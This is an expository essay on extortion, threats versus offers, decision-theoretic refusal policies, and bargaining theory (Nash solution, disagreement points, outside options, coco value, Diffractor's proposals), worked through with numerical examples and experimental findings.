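A more careful proposal from the same discussion sets the default at what the other party would do if she did not model you as someone who responds to incentives. If Ann thought that nothing she said could affect Ben's behaviour, she would gain nothing by announcing a punishment or a price. Harming him and helping him would each lower her payoff by 1, so she would idle. The default is then 0, and both of her proposals get the expected labels. In the drowning child case, the passer-by's demand for $1,000 is extortion if he would have rescued the child anyway, but he is selling a service if he cares only about money.

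Another reader objected that "an agent incapable of responding to incentives" does not describe a specific agent. Ben might ignore Ann because he never pays anyone, because he pays everyone, or because he tosses a coin, and she would treat him differently in each case. The 2010 post's author made a similar point about the pond, suggesting that perhaps the parent gives away $1,000 by default, since children then survive.

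The proposer also noticed that the proposal rewards spite. Suppose Ann trains herself to enjoy Ben's losses, so that harming him is worth 1 to her instead of -1. She would now harm him even if he could not respond, which makes -6 the default and turns her demand for 4 into an offer. The proposer replied that Ann would not have changed herself unless she had expected people to respond to incentives, so one should imagine her as she was before the change. That seems right if she became spiteful to collect payments. But someone then has to establish why she became spiteful, and there is rarely a record of that.

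*Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions a simpler version, in which the default is what an agent would do if it only maximised its own utility. By this test, a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency is technically extortion, at least for complete egoists, who would otherwise walk past. Most people regard such a law as legitimate because it makes the average person better off.

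### Choosing a policy for the whole game

Ben can decide whether to pay without classifying the proposal as a threat or an offer. He needs to choose a policy for responding to Ann's demands, and to consider how that policy affects her earlier decision to make them. A comment on the 2010 post says that paying a blackmailer makes him more likely to spend his time digging up secrets or kidnapping your relatives, which you don't want, whereas buying from a trader makes him more likely to stock things you need.

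Let x be Ben's payoff if Ann makes the proposal and he pays, y his payoff if she makes it and he refuses, and d his payoff if she makes no proposal. Let P be the probability that she makes it if his policy is to pay, and R the probability if his policy is to refuse. His expected payoffs are

Paying: P · x + (1 − P) · d

Refusing: R · y + (1 − R) · d

so a policy of paying is better exactly when P · (x − d) > R · (y − d).

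If Ann can predict Ben perfectly, she threatens him only if he would pay, because she gets 4 from a payer and loses 1 by harming a refuser. For the threat, P is therefore 1 and R is 0, so a policy of paying gives Ben -4 and a policy of refusing gives him 0. The same probabilities apply to the offer if Ann doesn't make offers that Ben will reject, but in that case paying gives him 2 and refusing gives him 0. He should refuse the threat and accept the offer, even though paying leaves him 2 better off than refusing once either proposal has arrived.

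Suppose Ann predicts Ben's policy correctly with probability p, makes a proposal whenever she expects him to pay, and always carries out her threats.

| Accuracy p | Threat: Ben pays | Threat: Ben refuses | Offer: Ben pays | Offer: Ben refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | -2 | -3 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | -2.4 | -2.4 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | -3.6 | -0.6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 1 | -4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Ben does better to refuse the threat whenever p is above 0.6. When p is 0.5, her predictions are no better than chance, so his policy has no effect on whether she threatens him, and he might as well pay to avoid the larger loss.

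The number d is a prediction of what Ben gets if Ann makes no proposal, and his evidence about her can show that it is wrong. It resembles a default, but nobody has to decide which of Ann's possible acts is the default one. Adding a constant to all of Ben's payoffs leaves x − d and y − d unchanged. Adding it only to x and y changes the advice, as it should, because it changes whether he wants Ann to make the proposal.

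This also answers the complaint that the default is irrelevant once a demand has arrived. A reader of the 2010 post compared the blackmailer leaving you alone with the Flying Spaghetti Monster paying him $1,000, neither of which happened. A convincing commitment to refuse could have brought about the first, but no commitment could have brought about the second. This is a reason to care about the branch without a demand, and it doesn't apply to every imaginable alternative.

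The slave in Nozick's example should perform the task if it is less unpleasant than a beating. He would be beaten without the proposal, so he has reason to want such proposals. Comparing the proposal with what usually happens gives the same conclusion, but this does not excuse the owner. The conclusion also depends on Nozick's stipulation that the beatings have nothing to do with the slave's behaviour. If the owner had begun them so that he could later offer to stop in exchange for work, a slave known to comply would have encouraged them.

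Frankfurt's merchant also becomes easier to understand. Customers don't want higher prices, and prices may rise if merchants know that everyone will pay them. But one customer among thousands has almost no influence on the price, so P and R are nearly equal, and she should buy the goods if they are worth the money to her.

Warnings work in much the same way. *Coercion: Nozick* (2026), another handout from the same course, describes an employer who announces that he will close the business if his workers vote for a union. By Nozick's account, this is a threat if he would rather stay open and has committed himself to closing only to influence the vote. It is a warning if he would rather close and is just informing them. The handout treats it as disputed which of the two it is when he would close regardless but announces it to deter the workers. For the workers, his reason for the announcement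 matters less than whether he would close even if he hadn't made it, because in that case a reputation for ignoring such announcements can't save their jobs.

Ben will sometimes refuse an offer for the same reason he refuses threats. If he accepts any price below 5, Ann can ask for 4.9 and leave him with 0.1. If she knows that he refuses to pay more than 3, she does best to ask for 3, and he gets 2. He should therefore refuse a price of 4.9, even though paying it would leave him better off than not dealing with her. Defining extortion as any proposal whose target would gain from being known in advance to refuse it would therefore include some hard bargaining that few people would call extortion.

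### When refusal does not deter

Ben's policy helps him only if Ann considers it before she acts and he can stick to it. Once she has threatened him, he loses 4 by paying and 6 by refusing. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that a follower of causal decision theory, who ranks acts by their effects, gives in to a threat that is credible enough. Updateless decision theory instead ranks policies as if the agent had not yet learned which situation it would face, so an updateless agent can refuse.

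People can often reach the same result by thinking about their reputation. If Ben pays 4 to avoid losing 6, he saves 2. But if other people hear that he paid and threaten him too, each new threat he gives in to costs him another 4. Paying is then worthwhile only if it attracts, on average, fewer than 0.5 further threats.

The policy fails against an opponent who committed herself without considering his policy. Suppose Ann has signed an irrevocable order to threaten Ben and to harm him if he refuses. P and R are then both 1, and Ben does better to pay. If he can't tell whether she has signed such an order, his best policy depends on the probability k that she has. Assume that otherwise she predicts him perfectly. If his policy is to pay, he always loses 4, because Ann threatens him whether or not she is committed. If his policy is to refuse, he loses 6k on average, so refusing is better when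 k is below 2/3.

But k depends on how people usually respond. If a fraction s of people pay, a commitment to threaten whoever comes along earns Ann 4s − (1 − s) = 5s − 1 per victim, so she gains if more than one person in five pays. A widespread habit of refusing can therefore make such commitments unprofitable, but each person who refuses before the habit is established may lose 6.

Ann's acquired taste for harming Ben raises the same problem. Ben should pay her if she already has the taste, but if she was still deciding whether to acquire it and could foresee how he would respond, he should have had a policy of refusing. The analysis needs a starting point, and an earlier one may turn her taste from a fixed fact into a choice that Ben's policy could have influenced.

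Better prediction doesn't determine whether the threatener or the victim gives way. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents that can read each other's source code. The threatener might see that the victim will refuse, and so make no threat. Or the victim might see that the threatener has made a binding commitment, and pay. The essay finds no obvious solution and mentions an argument that the worse predictor may have the advantage when abilities are unequal. If Ann wants to extort Ben and can predict him, but he can't predict her, Ben can commit to refusing and rely on Ann to notice. He may not notice any commitment she makes.

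If both commit, Ann harms Ben and they end up with -1 and -6. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, worries about this outcome among powerful AI systems in *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda*. Such systems might be able to create subagents bound to instructions that others can inspect. They could then promise to cooperate with anyone who makes the same promise, but they could also lock in demands that can't all be met. The policy-level answer to what Ben should do is based on how Ann's choices depend on his, but this dependence is itself in dispute when each side bases its commitment on a guess about the other's.

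An audience can also make it profitable to punish someone who refuses. In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Armstrong imagines an extorter with twenty targets. If one of them resists, the extorter can punish him to deter the other nineteen from resisting. Harming Ben costs Ann 1, but she gains 4 if it persuades one other neighbour to pay. She may therefore carry out the threat even if she knew from the start that Ben would refuse.

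Armstrong contrasts this with what he calls brinksmanship, in which someone threatens to wreck a deal unless he gets better terms. People can resist brinksmanship more easily, because a reputation for wrecking deals drives other partners away. This assumes that those partners can take their business elsewhere. In the discussion of his post, a reader brought up Walmart's pressure on its suppliers. A small supplier that can't survive without its only large customer has to accept almost any terms, and that customer's refusal to buy can ruin it as surely as sabotage.

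The incentives reverse when one victim faces many possible extorters, as when a government faces many groups that might take hostages. The government gains more from a reputation for refusing, and no group gains much from showing other victims that it carries out its threats. With many extorters and many victims, both sides have reputations to protect, and Armstrong expects several fairly stable patterns of behaviour to be possible. Between two superpowers with no audience of comparable strength, he thinks there is no clear default and no best way to behave.

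## The disagreement point in bargaining

Ben's policy of refusing bad proposals doesn't determine the price of Ann's help. Any price between 1 and 5 leaves both of them better off than if she idles, so each has a reason to hold out for a better price. To predict the price, economists use a baseline called the disagreement point, the pair of payoffs they assume the parties will get if they reach no agreement.

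### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave the standard formulation. In current notation, a bargaining problem is a set S of payoff pairs that two people can reach by agreement, and a point d = (d₁, d₂) that they get without one. Nash's solution is the pair (u₁, u₂) in S that maximises the product of their gains,

(u₁ − d₁) · (u₂ − d₂)

among the pairs that leave neither of them below d.

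If the parties can pay each other money, the solution is simple. Let M be the largest total they can reach together. Their gains then add up to M − d₁ − d₂, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. Each party therefore gets d plus half of the joint gain:

u₁ = M/2 + (d₁ − d₂)/2

u₂ = M/2 − (d₁ − d₂)/2

For Ann and Ben, M is 4. The split depends on what happens if they don't agree:

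| Without an agreement | d (Ann, Ben) | Ann gets | Ben gets | Ben pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann idles | (0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Ann is absent | (0, 1) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Ann harms Ben | (−1, −6) | 4.5 | −0.5 | 5.5 |

With two people, these are the same as their Shapley shares.

Without money, the gains need not be equal. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can only swap their belongings. Bill ends up giving Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60. If Bill kept the ball, they would gain 14 and 4, and the product would fall to 56. The two men's gains can't be compared, because each man's utility has its own arbitrary unit, so Bill's larger number doesn't make the deal unfair to Jack.

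Attitudes to risk also affect the bargain. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, describes a country negotiating with the European Union over the tariff t, between 0 and 1, that it may charge during accession. The Union's payoff is 1 − t, and both sides get 0 if talks fail. If the country's payoff is t, Nash's solution sets the tariff at 1/2. If its payoff is the square root of t, which makes it risk-averse, the tariff falls to 1/3. The disagreement point is the same in both cases, but a risk-averse negotiator is less willing to take a gamble that might end there.

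### Axioms that take d as given

Nash derived the product from general requirements that a solution should meet. Kıbrıs lists four:

- Pareto optimality: no other possible agreement would make one party better off without making the other worse off.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, the parties get equal payoffs.
- Scale invariance: if we add a constant to all of one party's payoffs, or multiply them by a positive number, the solution changes in the same way and in no other.
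- Contraction independence: if the parties would choose some agreement and then learn that certain others are unavailable, they still choose it.

To prove this, we use scale invariance to shift the payoffs until d is (0, 0) and stretch them until the pair with the largest product is (1, 1). No pair in S can then have a total above 2. If one did, the parties could agree on a lottery with a small chance of that pair and (1, 1) otherwise, and the product of their expected payoffs would exceed 1. S therefore fits inside a larger symmetric set whose highest total is 2. By symmetry and Pareto optimality, the solution for the larger set is (1, 1), and by contraction independence, it is also the solution for S.

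The proof works for any d that leaves both parties room to gain, since its first step shifts all the payoffs so that d becomes zero. The axioms determine how the agreement depends on d, but the modeller has to supply d. For Ann and Ben, the axioms support (2, 2) if d is (0, 0), and they support (4.5, −0.5) equally well if d is (−1, −6).

Nash thought the bargaining problem itself determines the right baseline. He wrote that "one anticipation is especially distinguished", namely the absence of cooperation. This seems to answer the sceptic of 2010, who couldn't see what separates one counterfactual from the others. Kıbrıs explains that disagreement is special because any one party can bring it about by refusing, whereas an agreement needs everyone's consent. This distinction comes from the rules of the negotiation, so it doesn't require a theory of inaction.

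"No agreement" identifies a single outcome only if neither party has anything left to decide after a refusal. Nash's "The Bargaining Problem" (1950) meets this condition because it covers only cases in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent. In its example, Bill and Jack simply keep their own belongings if they don't agree on a trade. But if Ben refuses Ann's price, she can still either do nothing or harm him, so "no agreement" could mean either outcome.

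### Deadlock and breakdown

Talks can also fail in different ways. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, looked for the right disagreement point, d, by modelling the negotiation as a series of alternating offers. In one model the parties want to settle because they are impatient, and in the other because talks might break down. Each model has only one perfect equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies in which neither party relies on a threat it wouldn't carry out. As the pressure to settle becomes negligible, this equilibrium approaches Nash's solution, provided the modeller chooses the right d.

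Suppose Ann and Ben take turns proposing a division of the 4 units, and they are impatient, so each round of delay reduces the value of any deal by 10%. Neither gets anything while they argue. If Ann proposes, Ben can refuse and make the next proposal. He will therefore accept 90% of what a proposer can expect to get, and Ann has no reason to offer more. If the proposer gets x, then 4 − x = 0.9x, so x is about 2.11 and the other party gets about 1.89. Shorter rounds reduce the value of a deal by less, so the advantage of going first shrinks. If each round reduces the value by 1%, the split is 2.01 to 1.99, and it approaches (2, 2) as the rounds get shorter still.

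This is Nash's solution with d set to the deadlock payoffs, which the parties get while they keep arguing. If one party is less patient, the limit is an unequal version of this solution. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein 1989), a survey, gives a formula in which each party's share is proportional to the other's discount rate. If Ann's discount rate is twice Ben's, she gets a third of the 4 units.

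In the other model, the parties don't mind waiting, but each refusal carries a small chance that some outside event will end the talks for good. They fear this breakdown, so d is what they would have after it. Suppose Ann rents her house, and her landlord may sell it at any time to someone who will leave it empty. During a deadlock she lives next door to Ben and idles, and he has 0. After the sale she is gone, and he has 1. If impatience drives them to agree, d is (0, 0) and they split the money (2, 2). If they worry only about the sale, d is (0, 1) and they split it (1.5, 2.5).

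The choice between Ann's idleness and her absence has come up for almost every kind of baseline so far, and here a fact about the negotiation settles it. When both pressures operate, Binmore and colleagues place d between the two points. If λ is the rate at which breakdowns occur, ρᵢ is party i's rate of impatience and bᵢ is what party i gets after a breakdown, measured from a deadlock payoff of zero, then

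dᵢ = λbᵢ / (λ + ρᵢ)

If the chance that the house is sold in a given week (λ) equals the rate at which each of them discounts payoffs over that week (ρ), Ben's disagreement payoff is 0.5 and the split is (1.75, 2.25).

For wage negotiations, the survey recommends setting the disagreement point at what each side receives during a strike. A worker's disagreement payoff is then her strike pay, and the employer's is whatever the idle factory earns. Economists who model wages have often instead used what the worker could earn in another job.

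This seems the best available account of what d stands for, because it replaces a convention with a prediction. But it requires the modeller to know why the parties want to settle, which outsiders can rarely observe. It also takes their conduct during a deadlock as given.

### Outside options

Another job is an outside option, which a party gets by leaving the negotiation for good. Suppose a contractor in the next village could do for Ben what Ann does, at a price that leaves him with 1. The alternating-offers model doesn't include this 1 in d, even though Ben would have it without a deal with Ann. Ben expects 2 if he keeps negotiating, so he wouldn't leave for 1, and Ann can ignore any threat to leave. His option affects the deal only if it is worth more than 2, in which case Ann must match it to keep him but needn't offer more.

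The table compares the two treatments for different values of Ben's option, when both parties get 0 during a deadlock and the rounds are very short.

| Ben's outside option | Split if it is used as d (Ann, Ben) | Split if it is a floor (Ann, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| 1 | (1.5, 2.5) | (2, 2) |
| 2 | (1, 3) | (2, 2) |
| 3 | (0.5, 3.5) | (1, 3) |

The two treatments also differ in how much Ben gains from finding a cheaper contractor. If the option is part of d, he gains from any reduction in the contractor's price, so it pays him to spend money on the search. If the option is a floor, a contractor who would leave him with 2 is worth no more to him than one who would leave him with nothing.

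The result depends on the rules for leaving. In the standard version, a party can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to keep him. The survey reports a variant by Avner Shaked in which a party can leave as soon as the other side refuses his offer, as a dealer might by hanging up the telephone. This lets him present an offer as final, and the other side believes him in some equilibria but not in others. Binmore and colleagues found it worrying that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached very different conclusions about outside options with another model.

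In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested two ways of treating an outside option with human bargainers. The first predicts that the option is irrelevant unless the bargainer would take it. The second, which is common practice, uses the option as the disagreement point, d. The first performed well by comparison.

A later experiment, reported in Heinicke, Mill and Orzen's *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option* (2024), complicates the interpretation. Pairs of people divided 100 tokens online. They had 60 seconds to send and revise proposals and couldn't otherwise communicate. If time ran out, they received disagreement payoffs that both had known from the start. Nobody could leave early to collect these payoffs, so they are part of d and not outside options. In one version, the payoffs were 30 and 60. Nash's solution splits the remaining 10 tokens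 equally, giving 35 and 65. But when pairs agreed, the player with 30 got almost all of the 10 tokens, as if the other player's 60 were only a minimum.

Heinicke and colleagues suggest that people are drawn towards equal shares. Someone who wants an even split but has to give a partner at least 60 to get a deal will also offer 60, so an attraction to equality can produce the same result as the argument about empty threats to leave. The success of the floor prediction in 1989 is good evidence against using outside options as d, but weaker evidence that people reason as the alternating-offers model assumes.

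### Why groups' threats are constraints

The same choice arises when several people bargain and some of them could break away together. *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats* (Ray and Vohra, 2024) approaches it through axioms, without modelling the order of offers. Each player has a disagreement payoff, which she gets if no group has formed. Each smaller group also has threats, which are payoffs its members could get by leaving together. A threat blocks an agreement if it gives every member of the group more than the agreement does. Ray and Vohra prove that only one rule satisfies their axioms. Among the agreements that no threat blocks, it selects those that maximise the product of everyone's gains over their disagreement payoffs. Threats therefore affect which agreements are allowed, but gains are still measured from the disagreement payoffs.

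In one example, three players can share 1 unit. Players 1 and 2 can get 0.8 together without player 3, but no other pair or single player can get anything.

| How the pair's 0.8 enters | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is ignored | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Half is subtracted for each of the pair | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| The pair can leave with any division of it | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
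| The pair can leave only with an equal division | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Players 1 and 2 could be swapped in the last row. Ray and Vohra prefer this version because it makes the pair follow the same bargaining rule as the whole group. If players 1 and 2 left, they would split the 0.8 equally. Player 1 therefore has no reason to leave if she already has 0.4, and her refusal is enough to prevent the departure.

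Scale invariance requires subtracting disagreement payoffs. Adding 10 to all of Ann's payoffs, including her disagreement payoff, changes nothing real, and subtracting her disagreement payoff removes the 10. Ray and Vohra add an "expansion axiom" for threats. Suppose the rule chooses agreement x when y is the only alternative and no group blocks either. Then there must be some way to scale up everyone's payoffs from both agreements, without changing the threats, so that the rule still chooses x.

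They give an example of a rule that fails this test. Three players choose between payoffs of (3, 3, 1) and (2, 2, 4), and the rule subtracts 1 from the payoffs of players 1 and 2 because together they could get 2. The products are then 2 × 2 × 1 and 1 × 1 × 4, so the rule is indifferent. If all the payoffs double and the rule still subtracts 1, the products become 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 and 3 × 3 × 8 = 72, and the rule chooses the second agreement. Scaling up the payoffs by any other factor has the same effect. The pair's threat to leave therefore affects the choice, even though they would do better under either agreement than by leaving.

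The axiom matters only when the rule is indifferent between two agreements, so it is a mild requirement for such a definite result. Someone who thinks that people with a strong alternative should get more, even if they would never use it, would presumably reject the axiom. Ray and Vohra also leave it to whoever applies the theory to decide whether what Ben could get alone is his disagreement payoff, a separate threat or both.

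### When the parties choose d

So far the situation has determined d. Harsanyi and Selten called this fixed threats, and contrasted it with variable threats, where each party can choose how to retaliate if talks fail and can commit to doing so. Nash extended his theory to variable threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953).

Nash's game has two stages. In the first, each party makes a binding threat, which is the strategy it will follow if there is no agreement. The two threats together determine the disagreement point, d. In the second stage, each party demands a payoff. They get what they demanded if the demands are compatible, and d otherwise.

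The second stage alone has many equilibria, because if Ann is sure to demand 3 of the 4 units, Ben can do no better than demand 1. Nash eliminated most of them by assuming that the parties are slightly unsure how much there is to share. Demanding more then increases a party's risk of ending up at d and losing their gain over d. As the uncertainty shrinks, every equilibrium with some chance of agreement approaches the solution that maximises the product of gains.

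Both parties can foresee this when they choose their threats. With transferable money, the formula for Nash's solution gives Ann half of M plus half of the difference between her disagreement payoff and Ben's. M doesn't depend on the threats, so she wants that difference to be as large as possible, and Ben wants it to be as small as possible. Their interests in choosing threats are therefore completely opposed. Let V be the value of this contest, meaning the difference that results when both play it as well as they can. The final payoffs are

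Ann: M/2 + V/2

Ben: M/2 − V/2

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, call this pair the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. They derive it by splitting every payoff pair (A, B) into a shared part, which gives each player (A + B)/2, and an opposed part, which gives the first player (A − B)/2 and the second (B − A)/2. The players jointly maximise the shared part, and a payment then adjusts the result by the value of the opposed part. Other theories of variable threats, by Howard Raiffa, by Selten, and by Ehud Kalai and Robert Rosenthal, give the same answer when money is transferable. *Cooperative strategic games* (2021), a later generalisation, also gives the coco value for two players, including when they have private information.

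Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, illustrate the formula with two hot-dog vendors who each choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1. If they choose the same place, they split the customers equally.

| | Second vendor at the airport | Second vendor at the beach |
|---|---|---|
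| First vendor at the airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| First vendor at the beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Without an agreement, both vendors do best to go to the beach, where they make $400 between them. They would make $680 if the second vendor went to the airport, so M/2 is $340. In the contest over the difference, both again choose the beach, so each vendor's threat is only to do what he would have done anyway. The difference at the beach is $200, so V/2 is $100. The first vendor ends up with $440 and the second with $240, so the first pays the second $160 to go to the airport.

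That isn't true of Ann. Her payoff minus Ben's is 0 if she idles, −6 if she helps and 5 if she harms him, and Ben has no moves. She therefore threatens to harm him, which makes V equal to 5. The final payoffs are 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 for her and 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 for him, so he pays 5.5 for help that is worth 5. He would have been better off if she had idled, and better off still if she had never moved in, even though she never carries out the threat and the agreement is efficient.

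If harming Ben were impossible, the formula would give each of them 2, so Ann gains 2.5 from having an option she doesn't use. This follows from one of the axioms for the coco value, which requires that a player who gains an extra strategy never ends up with less. The other axioms require that the total is as large as possible, that a player who is ahead in every outcome gets more, that adding constants to the payoffs only shifts the result, and that adding a mixture of existing strategies changes nothing. Kalai and Kalai defend the axiom about extra strategies from the viewpoint of an arbiter, who needs the parties to reveal all their options to find the largest total. This is a good reason not to punish Ann for revealing that she can help, but harming Ben never increases the total, so it is a poor reason to reward her for revealing that she can harm him.

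The theory also requires binding agreements and side payments, and it assumes that people care only about expected money. It works only for two players, because the contest over a difference has no standard value for three or more. Kalai and Kalai recommend the coco value mainly as a fair and efficient settlement and don't claim that it describes how people bargain.

### Whether the threat is credible

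Because harming Ben costs Ann 1, she does better to idle if talks have failed and she has no one else to impress. Ben can predict this, so the disagreement point is (0, 0) again. Nash's game avoids this problem by making threats binding, but it doesn't explain how Ann binds herself. It is easier to see how much this assumes if harming Ben costs her 5.9. The difference between their payoffs if she harms him is then 0.1, so according to the theory she still makes the threat. She commits herself to losing 5.9 if talks fail, in order to raise her share from 2 to 2.05.

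Binmore and colleagues share the economist Thomas Schelling's doubts about whether people can make such commitments. An opponent can dismiss talk of a final offer as bluster unless sticking to it would be in the speaker's interest. The survey also describes a model by Vincent Crawford in which the parties can back down from their demands, but don't know the penalty for doing so when they make them. Talks can end in deadlock, and a larger penalty doesn't necessarily make deadlock less likely.

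The order of moves also matters. In Nash's game, Ann commits to her threat before Ben makes his demand, so he bargains from the disagreement point d that her threat creates. He cannot commit beforehand to paying nothing to people who threaten him, which was his best policy against an opponent who could predict him.

Reputation could take the place of a binding commitment. Dilip Abreu and David Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, modelled two parties who act in every period while they bargain and can sign a binding contract at any time. Each has a small chance of being a stubborn type who follows a fixed rule, so a rational player can gain by imitating one. As that chance shrinks towards zero, the payoffs approach those of Nash's threat game. This makes the theory more plausible for long relationships, in which Ann could harm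 Ben a little each week until he gave in, but not for a single encounter with no aftermath.

Heinicke and colleagues tested a threat of that kind. They ran two more versions of the experiment, in which one player, B, had a "nuclear option". If time ran out without an agreement, B could cut the other player A's payoff to zero and her own to 9 tokens. In one version the option was simply available. In the other, B had to activate it first, and if she did so during the talks, A saw a flashing warning. Activating the option didn't commit B to using it. The researchers assigned 742 people to groups, and each person played up to 11 rounds with different disagreement payoffs and partners. A never learned during the experiment whether B had used the option, so B couldn't build a reputation by using it.

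A selfish B would never use the option, because her ordinary disagreement payoff was always at least 30. 85% of the B players never used it, and it went unused in more than 97% of encounters. B was more likely to destroy the payoffs when A's disagreement payoff was higher and when her own was lower. When asked about their motives, B players most often mentioned retaliation, curiosity and anger. Participants also expected more destruction than there was, which gave the threat more force than its actual use justified.

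The results can be compared roughly with theory in the case where A's disagreement payoff was 60 and B's was 30. If nobody believes the threat, Nash's solution gives A 65 and B 35. If B can commit to it, d becomes (0, 9), and the solution gives A 45.5 and B 54.5, a gain of 19.5 for B. Compared with the version without the threat option, B's average payoff rose by 1.8 tokens when the option was available and by 6.7 when she could also activate it as a warning. The threat evidently had some effect, but far less than a binding commitment would have had in theory. A's average payoff fell by 7.4 tokens in the first version and 9.8 in the second, more than B gained, partly because some B players carried out the threat.

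When the payoffs were reversed, giving A 30 and B 60, Nash's theory predicted that B wouldn't make the threat, because using the option would reduce her lead over A from 30 to 9. B gained nothing from having the option in this case. The theory therefore seems better at predicting who can profit from a threat than how much they will get.

In some rounds, the players would have received more than 100 tokens in total by not agreeing, so any agreement left at least one of them worse off than ordinary disagreement. Such agreements became 10 percentage points more common when the option was available and 24 points more common when B had to activate it. They resemble Ben's payment of 5.5 for help worth 5, because in both cases people accept a loss to avoid a larger one. The option did not produce more agreements in the rounds where agreeing was worthwhile.

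Warnings changed what people offered. B players tended to activate the option after low offers, and A's offers were about 8 tokens higher afterwards. But averaged over all the disagreement payoffs, B earned no more with the option than without it in either version. A earned 2.5 tokens less when the option was simply available.

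## Fallback points that give threats no weight

If both parties can commit to threats, Ann gets 4.5 instead of 2 because she can harm Ben, although she never does. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* quantifies the resulting incentive to invent nastier threats. Suppose someone acquires an option that costs him nothing to use and that his opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid. This increases his lead over his opponent by $1,000 if talks fail, and the coco value gives him half of that increase, or $500.

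One response is to leave threats out of the theory. Houba and Bolt, in a survey of bargaining with threats, treat negotiations in which nobody has threats as the natural benchmark and as the first step in building models with threats. Anyone who wants this benchmark to determine the settlement must also decide what the parties would do in place of their threats.

### The axiom about extra options

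Diffractor proposes giving up the coco value's axiom that extra options never leave a player with less. To follow the argument with Ann's numbers, suppose she can only harm Ben, and he has a button that gives her 4.5 and him -0.5. He presses it, because otherwise he gets -6. If Ann then regains her other options, the axiom guarantees that she still gets at least 4.5. Removing the button makes no difference, because the two could arrange the same outcome with a payment. The same reasoning from Ben's side guarantees him at least -0.5. These two amounts add up to the total of 4, so neither player can get more.

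The weak step in the argument is giving Ann her options back. Ben might pay a lot to someone who was bound to harm him through no choice of her own, but it doesn't follow that he should pay as much to someone who could idle instead.

Diffractor's other example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If one driver has no steering wheel, a sensible opponent swerves, but if he gains one, the opponent can demand that he swerve some of the time. The extra option makes him worse off, so a rule that reflects this has to violate the axiom.

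### Falling back on an equilibrium

Diffractor proposes that the fallback be an equilibrium, in which each side does what is best for itself if talks fail, given what the other side does. The parties then choose the action with the largest total and split the gain equally. For Ann and Ben, the fallback is (0, 0), the same as when he doesn't believe her threat, and each gets 2.

The argument for this is again about credibility. Someone who chose his fallback because it hurts his opponent will regret the choice as soon as negotiations start to fail.

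An equilibrium fallback protects Ben only from harm that Ann gains nothing by causing. If Ann saves 1 by dumping rubbish on his field, which leaves him 6 worse off, she will dump it when talks fail. The fallback is then (1, -6) and the split is (5.5, -1.5), the same as with chosen threats. A reader of the post pointed out that people could also change their preferences before bargaining, so that a fallback more favourable to them becomes an equilibrium. The reader didn't think this a strong objection, since the scheme doesn't reward honesty about preferences anyway.

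The option that costs nothing to use also remains a problem, because a two-cent change in its cost shouldn't change what its holder earns by about $500. He is indifferent between using it and not using it, so either can be part of an equilibrium. If using it cost him a cent, the fallback would exclude it and he would earn nothing from it. If using it gained him a cent, the fallback would include it and he would earn about $500.

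Diffractor admits two large gaps in the proposal. One is that a game can have many equilibria. In Chicken, for example, suppose the drivers get 3 each if both swerve and lose 10 each if they crash. If only one swerves, he gets 0 and the other gets 4. The total is largest when both swerve, at 6.

| Fallback | Payoffs if talks fail | Split after an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The first driver goes straight, the second swerves | (4, 0) | (5, 1) |
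| A coin decides who swerves | (2, 2) | (3, 3) |
| The second driver goes straight, the first swerves | (0, 4) | (1, 5) |

The middle row is a correlated equilibrium, meaning that the drivers follow a shared random signal and neither gains by disobeying it if the other obeys. Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria because they are easier to compute than ordinary ones, and because any mixture of two is also an equilibrium. But this means the drivers can justify any share between 1 and 5 by using a biased coin. An even coin toss looks fair, but the theory gives no reason to choose it over a biased one.

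The other gap is that, with more than two players, the proposal has the same difficulty as the Shapley value in determining what the players outside a group do.

The reader who raised the point about preferences also defended chosen threats, arguing that a driver can adopt any policy, including going straight if talks fail, and should adopt that one if it gets him better terms. On this view, the missing steering wheel is a fair comparison because any driver can choose to act as if he had none. Ben's refusal of threats rested on the same kind of policy-level reasoning. But if both drivers follow it, they crash.

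The reader also suggested using whatever really happens when bargaining breaks down as the fallback point, so that both sides can be sure they prefer the settlement to the real alternative. But people never learn how the conflicts they avoided would have gone. One could look instead at the negotiations that did fail. Players in the experiment by Heinicke and colleagues rarely used their "nuclear option", so by this standard it should carry little weight. However, if future settlements depend on the record of failed negotiations, Ann has a reason to harm Ben the next time talks fail, to change that record.

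### The ROSE value

In a follow-up post, Diffractor proposed the ROSE value, which stands for "random-order surplus extraction". Imagine that one party has the initiative. She chooses an action and then pays the other party to respond in the way that makes their total as large as possible. He won't accept less than he could get by responding selfishly, so the most she can extract is the total minus that amount. Let e₁ be the most that Ann can extract when she has the initiative, e₂ the most that Ben can extract when he has it, and M the largest total. Averaging over who has the initiative gives

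Ann: M/2 + (e₁ − e₂)/2

Ben: M/2 − (e₁ − e₂)/2

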